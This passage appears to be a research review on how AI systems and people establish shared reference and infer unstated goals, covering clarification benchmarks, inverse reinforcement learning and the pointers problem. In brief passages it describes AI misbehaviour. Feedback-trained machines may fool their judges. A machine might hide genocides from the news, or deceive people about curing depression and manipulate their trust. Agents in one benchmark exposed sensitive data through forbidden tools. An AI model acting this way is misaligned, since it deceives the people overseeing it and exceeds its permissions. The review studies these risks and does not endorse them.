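GPT-4.1 was already an old model by September 2026, when Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, replayed moments from these games with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as well. They asked each model how likely each piece was to be the one the Helper meant. When they made the instruction vaguer, the models made more mistakes and reported more uncertainty. When they added look-alike pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but reported uncertainty barely changed. Often a model switched to a look-alike and reported about the same confidence as before. The models'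 reported uncertainty therefore reflected vague wording better than it reflected ambiguity caused by similar pieces on the board.

The models seldom asked clarifying questions. GPT-4.1 did so in response to 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 to 6.2% and GPT-5 to 16.7%. GPT-5 aimed its questions fairly well, asking about twice as often when the Worker in the original game had picked the wrong piece (22.3%) as when the Worker had picked the right one (11.1%).

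The same study tested whether people notice such errors. The 210 participants took the Helper's place, read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept what the Worker had done. The Worker had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

| What the person received | Accepted wrong pieces | Accepted right pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
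| The same, with doubt expressed about some of the wrong pieces | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with doubt expressed whenever the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

The original messages often repeated the Helper's words. Someone who says "place the pink piece" and hears back "I've placed the pink piece" will think they have been understood, and people in this study who had only that message could not tell when they had been misunderstood. Describing the chosen piece is an easy way to expose the mistake. Expressing doubt helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add it, but a working system doesn't have those answers. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people also rejected many more of the right pieces.

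### Learning to use short names

Developers can train models to shorten their descriptions as people do. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their examples from television:

1. They searched 2,000 scripts for things that characters first describe at length and later mention more briefly.
2. They made about 11,000 pairs of possible continuations in which the short later mention was the better one, and about 10,000 in which the full description was better because it was the first mention.
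3. They trained two small open models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the better continuation and to produce a special marker before anything that had come up earlier.

The test was a game in which a speaker has to get a listener to choose a word such as "dustpan" from four words without using any part of it. Each word came up six times. Without the training, models often made their messages longer as the game went on. With it, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%. The listener, another AI model, also became more accurate as the messages got shorter. People still did much better, ending at about 17 characters. Prompting models to shorten their messages, or showing them a few examples, did not work well. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, also from 2025, describes training for models that take in images as well as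 text.

A system can thus learn from records of other people's conversations to form shared names, but each pair still has to settle on the names during the game. Hua and colleagues add that their models only match the patterns in human dialogue more closely and, unlike people, don't weigh effort against success.

That leaves open whether such a model keeps track of which people have agreed on a short name with it. Researchers could test this by bringing in a new listener halfway through the conversation. A speaker that kept track would go back to the full description for the newcomer, who had not agreed on the short name. Infants of 18 months made a similar distinction between the adults who pointed for them.

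### Three ways to fail at a vague request

Outside the laboratory, people often give an AI agent a task and leave it to get on with it. Suppose Priya tells her assistant to "send the report to the team", and it sends the report to the wrong team. There are three possible causes:

1. Nothing available to the assistant indicated which team she meant, because she had settled that with a colleague in the corridor.
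2. The evidence was available, for example in a calendar entry for that morning's meeting with the sales team about the report, but the assistant didn't use it.
3. The assistant had reason to doubt which team she meant and sent the report without asking.

The first and third often occur together, since asking is the remedy for missing information. *iPrefBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a phone, separates the first cause from the second. The agent can infer some missing details from the user's past activity and can learn the rest only by asking. Many other benchmarks mix the two, so a low score doesn't show which ability the agent lacked.

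### Details that only the user has

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The answer is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ = 1 but x₀, the number she started with, is unknown, so the right question to ask is how many eggs she had at the start. An ambiguous request, by contrast, has several readings that each lead to an answer.

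Models chose the right question from a list more than 80% of the time in school mathematics but only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning. They failed on some problems that they could solve when given every fact. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The difference between solving a problem and identifying what information is missing from it still matters for interpreting newer tests.

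Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, started with longer tasks that agents could already do and removed details from the instructions. They then ran agents on each shortened task to find out what the missing detail was worth. If the agents always failed, the detail was essential. If they always succeeded, they could evidently infer it. On 100 shortened tasks involving a range of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 47% and recovered to 78% when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 42% and recovered to 74%. (A task counted as a success if one of three attempts worked.)

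The researchers chose half of the tasks because agents always failed them, so the size of the fall means little. The partial recovery is more informative, and it matches the pattern that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes in its review of such tests.

The kind of detail that was missing also mattered. When the instruction lacked a constraint, such as the budget for a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 37% of tasks, and asking added 41 points. When it lacked background, such as the meaning of a piece of jargon, the model succeeded on 92%, and asking added nothing. Only about a dozen tasks seem to have lacked background. Still, the difference makes sense, since general knowledge can supply the usual meaning of a term but not the limit that one person has in mind.

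A missing constraint is especially hard to deal with because the instruction may look complete without it. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents access to tools that the full instructions told them not to use. The agents exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with the full instructions, in 56 when the constraint was ambiguous, and in 98 when it was missing. An agent can ask about an ambiguous constraint, but it has to think of a missing one unprompted, as a careful human assistant might with confidential files.

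Shared reference would prevent some of these failures. The colleague who was in the corridor knows which team Priya means, and an assistant that had been part of that conversation would know too. But if Priya has never told anyone her budget, it isn't part of her common ground with anybody, and even her closest colleague would have to ask.

### Evidence that the agent already has

Agents also fail when they could have found the answer themselves. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed attempts by an agent running on GPT-5-mini from each of two benchmarks, one involving everyday apps and the other household tasks. In one recurring mistake, the agent found a relevant note or document, then acted on an assumption about its contents without reading it. More shared history with the user would not fix this mistake, because the agent needs to read what it has already found.

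An agent that asks too much may have the same weakness. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which a Claude Opus model had the order number it needed but also asked for the customer's account number. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its attempts on the software-tool tasks. Across all their tasks, an AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. In *Ambig-SWE*, a 2025 study of programming tasks, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, whereas DeepSeek and Qwen models asked at once, sometimes about things they could have looked up.

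Chen and colleagues found that assistants with the full record of their conversations did not use it, so more shared history would not help such systems.

Besides finding the relevant context, the assistant has to consider what the speaker could expect it to understand, as with the toy on the floor. If Priya doesn't know that the assistant can read her calendar, "the team" more likely means whichever team she and the assistant usually deal with. If she does know, the calendar entry is much better evidence of which team she means. An assistant can therefore search every file available to it and still choose the wrong team if it doesn't consider which files Priya was relying on. Shared reference would help the assistant judge which evidence counts.

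### Questions that the agent doesn't ask

Failure to ask is the best documented of the three problems. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of people talking to chatbots. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, the chatbots took steps to establish mutual understanding far less often than people did, and early failures to do so predicted trouble later in the conversation. Shaikh and colleagues used their findings to build a benchmark of 1,740 tasks. Only some of the tasks call for a clarifying question, so a model can't get a perfect score by always asking.

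Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much silence costs. They took 500 descriptions of software faults and had a model rewrite each as a short summary without the technical details. An agent then tried to fix the fault in one of three settings:

- It had the full description.
- It had only the summary.
- It had the summary and had to question a simulated user, who had the full description.

All six models did better when they asked questions than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of its performance with the full description. Yet models almost never asked without an explicit prompt. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents either a full description or a summary and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions in 56% of the cases with a summary and 8% of those with a full description. When the prompt stressed that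 questions were critical to success, the figures were 82% and 3%, so the model could tell the two apart better than its usual behaviour suggested. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt.

Pu and colleagues sometimes replaced a detail with a vague phrase instead of deleting it. They found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while agents were sometimes more likely to notice the gap when the detail was missing altogether. A person would have a strong reason to ask which file was meant. Someone who says "the file" assumes the listener knows which one, so a listener who doesn't know can tell that they lack common ground. The agents apparently took the phrase to mean any file that fitted.

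*AgentAbstain* describes similar failures in 2026 models. In five of its cases, the instruction contained a verb with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize", which could mean just saving something. None of the models pointed out the ambiguity to the user. These cases were selected as examples of failure, so they don't show how often models fail this way.

Questions interrupt the user, so it is sometimes better not to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions across 300 attempts when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was busy and should not be disturbed over minor details, and 266 when they said the user was waiting to answer. With the busy user, it completed less of the work but gained more from each question. An agent can also proceed without asking and say what it has assumed. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents handle everyday tasks, counts this separately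 from making an assumption silently. Telling Priya "I've sent it to the sales team" gives her a chance to correct the mistake, as the description of the chosen piece did in the puzzle study, although the report has already been sent.

Asking questions is one of the main ways to create shared reference, so shared reference doesn't fix an agent's failure to ask. An agent that already shared everything with its user would have no need to ask. Keeping track of the limits of their common ground would help the agent judge when a question is worth the interruption.

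Current models can build a good deal of common ground when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client until the agent is ready to start, and then builds the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent with the same information answers questions about what the client wants, so the researchers can score its understanding separately from its programming.

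| Model | Score on questions about the client's requirements | Tasks that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |

These agents had no history with the client, but after one conversation they got most of the requirements right. This suggests that a model trained on human data can acquire personal common ground by asking questions.

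Misunderstandings could account for many of the failures, so the gap between the two columns doesn't mean that programming was the main obstacle. A task passes only if every requirement is right, and each task has about five questions. An agent that had a 0.875 probability of understanding each of five requirements would understand all five only about half the time (0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51). Across the nine models in the study, those that understood the client better also delivered more working software (r = 0.89), although more capable models may simply be better at both.

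The test was also easier than real work in two respects. The instructions told the agents to clarify the important details, so the test did not measure whether they would have done so unprompted. The simulated client also had a complete list of requirements, and a second AI model checked each of its replies for accuracy. Real clients often discover a requirement only when they see something they don't want, so questions at the start can't bring it out.

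## Inferring values from behaviour when person and machine see a situation differently

Clients who can't list what they want still reveal some of it through their behaviour, such as which designs they reject. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's values from such behaviour. Its usual form assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation. If that picture is wrong, the machine can learn the opposite of what the person values.

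### From actions to rewards

The method runs a planner in reverse, as inverse planning does, but looks for a whole reward function instead of a single goal:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

R is a reward function, and ζ is the sequence of situations the person was in and actions they took. To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer works out how someone with reward function R would act if they planned well apart from occasional slips, then multiplies the probabilities of the actions the person took. The observer needs to know the dynamics, T, to do this, because they specify what each action leads to.

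Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what a person should do. Watching the person in more situations can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. If someone always takes the bus when it rains, seeing what they do on a dry day will help show whether they like buses or dislike getting wet.

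Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that more watching cannot remove. People plan imperfectly, so an observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner, meaning whatever turns a person's wishes into actions. Suppose a man loses every game of chess he plays. These explanations predict exactly the same moves:

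- He wants to win and plays badly.
- He wants to lose, but his planning works against his wishes, so he plays like a bad player who wants to win.
- He wants to make precisely the moves he makes, and he succeeds every time.
- He wants nothing and makes those moves anyway.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The last two explanations need little more than a description of his moves, while the sensible one must also separate his wishes from his weaknesses. The second only adds two minus signs to the first. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, but it holds for any language most people would consider reasonable.

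To infer someone's values from their behaviour, an observer needs assumptions that the behaviour can't supply, such as that people usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. A model trained on human writing could plausibly absorb them too. As with Quine's rabbit, an old friend faces the same problem as a machine, so the problem doesn't show that a machine must interact with a person to understand what they intend.

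### Alice and the unlocked building

A common assumption is that people know what their actions will lead to. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what happens when they don't. Alice wants coffee, and would much rather go to a family-run bakery than to a fast-food restaurant where she will have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could reach it by walking through one that is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked building, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

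Alice plans with a construal, a simplified picture of her situation, in which all the buildings are solid. Rane and colleagues propose inferring the construal together with the reward function:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

T̃ stands for the dynamics as the person construes them. The observer now asks which combination of wishes and beliefs best explains the behaviour.

Suppose an observer watches Alice buy coffee in three districts. In two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to a fast-food place. In the third, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. Assume she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

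| What might be true of Alice | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the doors | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers fast food, knows about the doors | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that she knows will give the bakery a 5% chance of being her favourite, while one who starts with all four possibilities equally likely will give it 91%. Without the trip to the third district, the second observer would give it only 35%, so allowing for construals reveals what someone wants only if their behaviour also provides the right evidence.

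Rane and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walkers in three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some of the blocks in the mazes had notches, shown as paler squares, that a walker could pass through. Some walkers used the notches and others treated every block as solid. The hardest case was a walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so could reach pink in only one maze. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. When walkers used the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

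The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred.

| Walker | People who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Used notches, preferred pink | 99% |
| Used notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Ignored notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Ignored notches, preferred pink | 70% |

People's answers correlated more closely with those of the joint method (r = 0.97) than with those of the standard one (r = 0.76), although each correlation is based on only four walkers. The 70% result is more informative because the walker in that case reached yellow twice as often as pink. However, the instructions had told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The study therefore shows that most people can reason about a construal once someone has described it to them, but not whether they would think of it themselves. The joint method's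 designers also gave it the two construals to choose between.

Outside a maze, nobody can list every construal in advance, so a machine would need some theory of which details people leave out. Rane and colleagues build on work by Mark Ho and others, who proposed in 2022 that people include a detail when it improves their plan enough to justify the mental effort. For example, an overtaking driver will think about the car in the next lane and ignore one parked at the roadside. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) presents a competing model and reanalyses two of Ho's experiments, which recorded the obstacles people inspected while planning a route. The new model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho's.

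### How much a wrong picture can cost

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D

The discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Rmax is the size of the largest reward available in one step. D is the largest difference between the true dynamics and the construed ones for any single action. It is the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If a door always opens but Alice thinks it sticks one time in twenty, D is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

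With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and D = 0.1, the limit is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The largest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a slight misunderstanding could in principle reduce the learner's return by nearly that much.

That is a worst case, and typical losses are probably much smaller. The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which includes an example of a mismatch where the loss is γ / (1 − γ) × D, or only 0.9 with the same numbers. The limit is uninformative for large misunderstandings. If Alice is certain that an open building is locked, D is 2 and the limit is 180, although no two plans can differ by more than 20. The paper proves the limit for a demonstrator who acts in a different environment from the learner's, for example by driving a different car. Alice acts in the real city and only imagines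 a different one, so the result may not carry over exactly.

A learner can guard against this mismatch without knowing exactly how the person sees the situation. Viano and colleagues designed a learner that prepares for a range of possible dynamics. In their example, a range of the right width removes the loss entirely, but one that is too wide makes the learner overcautious.

### Drivers who ignore ice

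*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine could treat a person's oversights as odd preferences, without modelling how the person construes the situation. The paper fitted a standard learner to the behaviour of a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. The learner could explain the driver's route by a liking for ice, random errors or impatience, but it did not reproduce the behaviour. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, whereas the learner crossed mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The paper tried only a few kinds of reward, so a more elaborate one might have fitted. Even then, it would be dangerous for a car to choose routes on the assumption that the driver likes ice.

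Banerjee and colleagues also used about 12 minutes of driving, in scenes based on real roads, to infer what simulated drivers tended to overlook. But they told the learner what the drivers wanted. Inferring wishes and oversights together is harder, because either can explain the same behaviour. They have not yet tested their method on human drivers.

### Games in which only the person knows the goal

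Unlike Alice buying coffee, someone with a robot helper might be trying to teach it, and the robot could act as well as watch. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Both try to maximise the expected total of R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ is the goal that only the person knows. The machine benefits from learning θ because its reward depends on the person's real goal. Training on human feedback, by contrast, can reward a machine for fooling the person who judges it.

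The standard definition leaves out Alice's problem because it lets the person's actions depend on the true situation. It also doesn't specify how the machine should interpret those actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if the machine wrongly assumes the person is teaching it.

Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use either, while a person who is teaching will deliberately cross the grass to show that it is allowed. Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it had no opinion beforehand and assumes the person is just walking, it should put the probability that the grass is forbidden at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. If it assumes the person is teaching, it will be certain that the grass is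 forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was just walking.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where a person and a robot share a payoff, a robot that wrongly expects teaching does no better than one that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour. When the person isn't teaching, a robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that expects teaching. If the person then starts to teach, the robot that expects ordinary behaviour does no worse than before, because teaching is by definition an improvement for it.

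Another test used data from 60 people who had crossed grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half the people were told that a learner would watch them and that they would get a bonus if the learner did well. A robot then had to infer which colours were safe, using a model of each person as either a teacher or an ordinary walker. The ordinary-walker model made the robot more accurate with both groups, although the difference was not significant for the people who were trying to teach. Only 70% of those people fitted the teacher model better.

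Milli and Dragan prove that one model of people can predict their actions more accurately than another and still be worse at inferring their goals. Inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another, and a model can predict common actions well while getting that comparison wrong.

A machine therefore needs evidence that an action is meant for it before it treats the action as a message. Infants in the object-choice task seemed to need such evidence too.

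### Helping to build a house nobody has described

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and builds it from blocks. The assistant can't see the blueprint and gets no instructions, but it can add and remove blocks too. It works like this:

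1. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each place, and what the person will do next.
2. A search procedure tries out sequences of moves against those predictions.
3. The assistant makes the move that seems most useful, then updates its predictions when the person acts.

The assistant practised with a simulated person, which the researchers built by combining a planner with recordings of just five people. In tests on new houses, the simulated person needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the assistant's help. With an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, it still needed 241.

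Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that a machine can work out an unstated goal from behaviour, and that it can learn to do this from a simulated partner. The assistant still had to watch each player to find out which house they wanted. The players all had a definite goal and could see the same blocks as the assistant, so the experiment did not test whether the assistant could help someone with mistaken beliefs about the site. The theory is also incomplete. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding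 the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing.

### Modelling a construal without sharing it

Rane and colleagues conclude that people and machines must align their concepts before they can align their values, but their example supports a weaker claim. To understand Alice, the observer has to represent a city in which the building is locked. It doesn't have to believe the building is locked, and it would be a worse guide if it did. Alice doesn't need to know that anyone is watching, and she and the observer don't need to have built up a picture of the city together, since three trips were enough. Infants of 18 months can also learn what an adult knows just by watching her.

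The machine needs to have the right explanation among those it considers. If it doesn't consider that someone might not know about a door, observing more trips won't lead it to that explanation. General knowledge can supply many such possibilities, since many people write about shortcuts they were slow to discover. Where general knowledge isn't enough, the machine could ask Alice whether she knows she can walk through the door.

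Sharing more information becomes useful once the machine tries to help Alice. If it only tells her to go straight ahead to the bakery, she will see a wall and assume the machine is wrong. It has to tell her about the door, so that they both know it is there.

### Language models and mistaken users

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, gave language models a problem much like Alice's. Someone walks away from an open Chinese restaurant, finds a Japanese one closed, and returns to the Chinese one even though a Mexican one is open. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most and Chinese food second. When GPT-4o chose among 20 explanations, it gave this one a probability of 1.2%, below the 5% it would get if all 20 were equally likely. When GPT-4o instead estimated how likely each move was under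 each explanation, given what the person could see at the time, the probability rose to 48.4%. The model evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but did not apply it when asked for the answer directly.

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested six models on 390 requests that rest on a mistaken belief. In one example, a programmer sees an error about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already there, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it achieves nothing. The researchers scored the models' solutions out of 100, and these are averages across four subject areas:

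| Model | Asked only to help | Asked to infer the user's belief and background as well | The same, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |

Prompting GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, raised its score only to 26. So considering what the user believed did help, at least for that model. Seeing the earlier conversation helped all three models much more, but the reason is less clear. With the conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for its solutions rose by 31 points, while its score for identifying the user's belief rose by only 14. The conversations also contained clues about the fault itself, which may account for much of the difference.

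Sometimes the machine sees the situation less well than the person does. The current version of *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named only 52% to 63% of the preferences behind a set of demonstrations, depending on the kind of preference. When the demonstrations showed fruit being washed before cutting, the model often left out the brief washing step and went straight to the cutting.

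Mistaken or incomplete requests are common. Ruan and colleagues analysed records of real programming sessions and judged that about 47% of users' instructions had a gap or an error. The agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. An agent that does notice can fix the programmer's error by switching environments without telling the programmer, who will then still think the package was missing and may ask for the same useless reinstallation again.

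## Whether an AI system's concepts can pick out what a person values

The programmer was wrong about the missing package, but the assistant shared the programmer's concept of a package. A machine could lack the concept that a person's wishes depend on, or have the concept and pursue something else. Either failure would be hardest to notice when the wishes concern things the person can't check, such as whether someone far away is happy.

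### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts by modeling a person simply, as someone who has a picture of the world and chooses the actions that look best according to it. The picture includes many latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which the person infers from what they see and hear. Let X stand for these variables and u(X) for how good the person considers the world to be. The person can choose actions only by using an expected value, E[u(X)], but they want u(X) itself to be high. For example, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be alive and well, and a forged letter saying so would not give them what they want.

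An AI system that tries to help a person has to find out what the things that person values correspond to in its own model of the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. The problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model of the world, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to what a person values. For example, someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, but an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts.

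Suppose a machine tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country.

| World | What happens | What the pictures show | The person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No genocide | Ordinary life | High |
| B | A genocide that gets little attention | Ordinary life | High |
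| C | A genocide | Ordinary life and a news report about mass graves | Low |

The person would rank B low too if they knew what was happening there. But if the machine treats the rankings as correct, the rule "genocide is bad" predicts the wrong ranking for B, while the rule "news reports about mass graves are bad" predicts the right ranking for all three worlds. A machine that acted on the second rule would try to keep genocides out of the news. More rankings of the same kind would only make it more confident in that rule.

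A machine that modelled what the person could see, as the joint method for construals does, could infer that the pictures of B gave no sign of the killing. But to consider that explanation, it needs its own variable for the killing and must treat the killing as something the person might care about. Allowing for mistaken beliefs therefore helps only if the machine already has the right concept.

Asking the person to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, according to Wentworth. People can't foresee everything an action will lead to, and some actions don't fit their understanding of the world. For example, a medieval farmer could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. Watching what people do doesn't reveal everything they value either. Most people's choices have no noticeable effect on a particular stranger on another continent, so those choices can't show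 how much people value the stranger's happiness.

### Having a concept and aiming at it

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) separates several difficulties that people tend to confuse. One is ontology mismatch, in which the machine divides up the world differently and nothing in its model matches the person's concept. Another is the compressed pointer problem. Nobody can write out human values in full, so developers have to give the machine something much smaller, such as a training signal, that directs it towards those values. Even if the machine has a concept that exactly matches the person's, the training signal could direct it at something else.

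An AI system may have no concept that matches what a person values, as in the case of depression. People often talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A machine might model all those problems in detail but have no variable for depression, while the people who want depression gone can't follow its model. The machine could try to convince them that it had cured depression, which would be deception. If it adopted their simpler picture instead, it would treat patients less well than it could.

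Demski proposes judging the machine by the person's own standards. By those standards, the machine's estimates of how depressed people are should track the truth, whether or not they match the person's own estimates. You might trust a leading psychiatrist to judge how depressed someone is better than you can, even if you don't understand the psychiatrist's theory.

This requires less than shared reference, since the machine and the person can have different concepts. But the person still needs good reason to believe that the machine's judgements are about the right thing. People sometimes trust experts without good reason, and a machine could manipulate them into trusting it, which Demski treats as a separate problem.

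### Concepts that any mind might form

Wentworth expects other minds to have concepts that match many human ones. For example, examining one tree tells you something about other trees, and an alien trying to predict what it would find on Earth could discover this too. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this idea to say that very different minds in the same environment will form roughly the same concepts, because those concepts are useful for prediction.

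Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a match is guaranteed. They start from Quine's point that two models can make identical predictions using different internal concepts. Suppose a person and a machine make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable to explain what the observations have in common. The person's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

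1. **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated parts of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one part from the exact state of the other.

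Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural, it is a function of the machine's variable, provided that variable meets the mediation condition. This condition requires the machine's variable to capture everything the two observations have in common. Since Λ can be recovered from each observation separately, it is part of what they have in common, so the machine's variable must contain it. They also prove that only natural variables have this guarantee. The machine might use X₁ as its variable, so Λ must be recoverable from X₁ alone, and the same is true for X₂. If the conditions hold only approximately, so do the results.

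Natural latents don't always exist, and some things people value seem to be poor candidates. Wentworth's earlier post mentions a smiling face that may be a fixed grin. If you can't tell whether a woman is happy from her face alone, or from a cheerful message she sent, her happiness fails the redundancy condition for those two observations. It might meet the condition for richer ones, such as complete records of two ordinary weeks in her life.

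The theorem also doesn't show how to find the function that turns the machine's variable into the person's. It guarantees only that such a function exists, so developers would still have to identify it before they could direct the machine's goal at its output.

### Measuring whether models converge

Comparisons between trained networks provide more direct evidence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common model of the world, even if one network learned from text and another from pictures. An important test of the hypothesis works like this:

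1. Take 1,024 pictures with captions. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
2. For each picture, find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. Do the same for its caption in the language model.
3. Count how many of the ten items are the same in both lists.

For one typical pair of models, 13.5% of the items match, compared with about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models matched vision models more closely.

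Part of the original evidence was an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) notes that wide networks can score highly on some similarity measures even if they have nothing in common. Deep networks also have more layers, so researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more chances to find a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items to see what scores would arise by chance. On linear CKA, a measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the test with ten neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85.

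*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust uncorrected scores. Language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to one another on CKA, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' design rather than from training.

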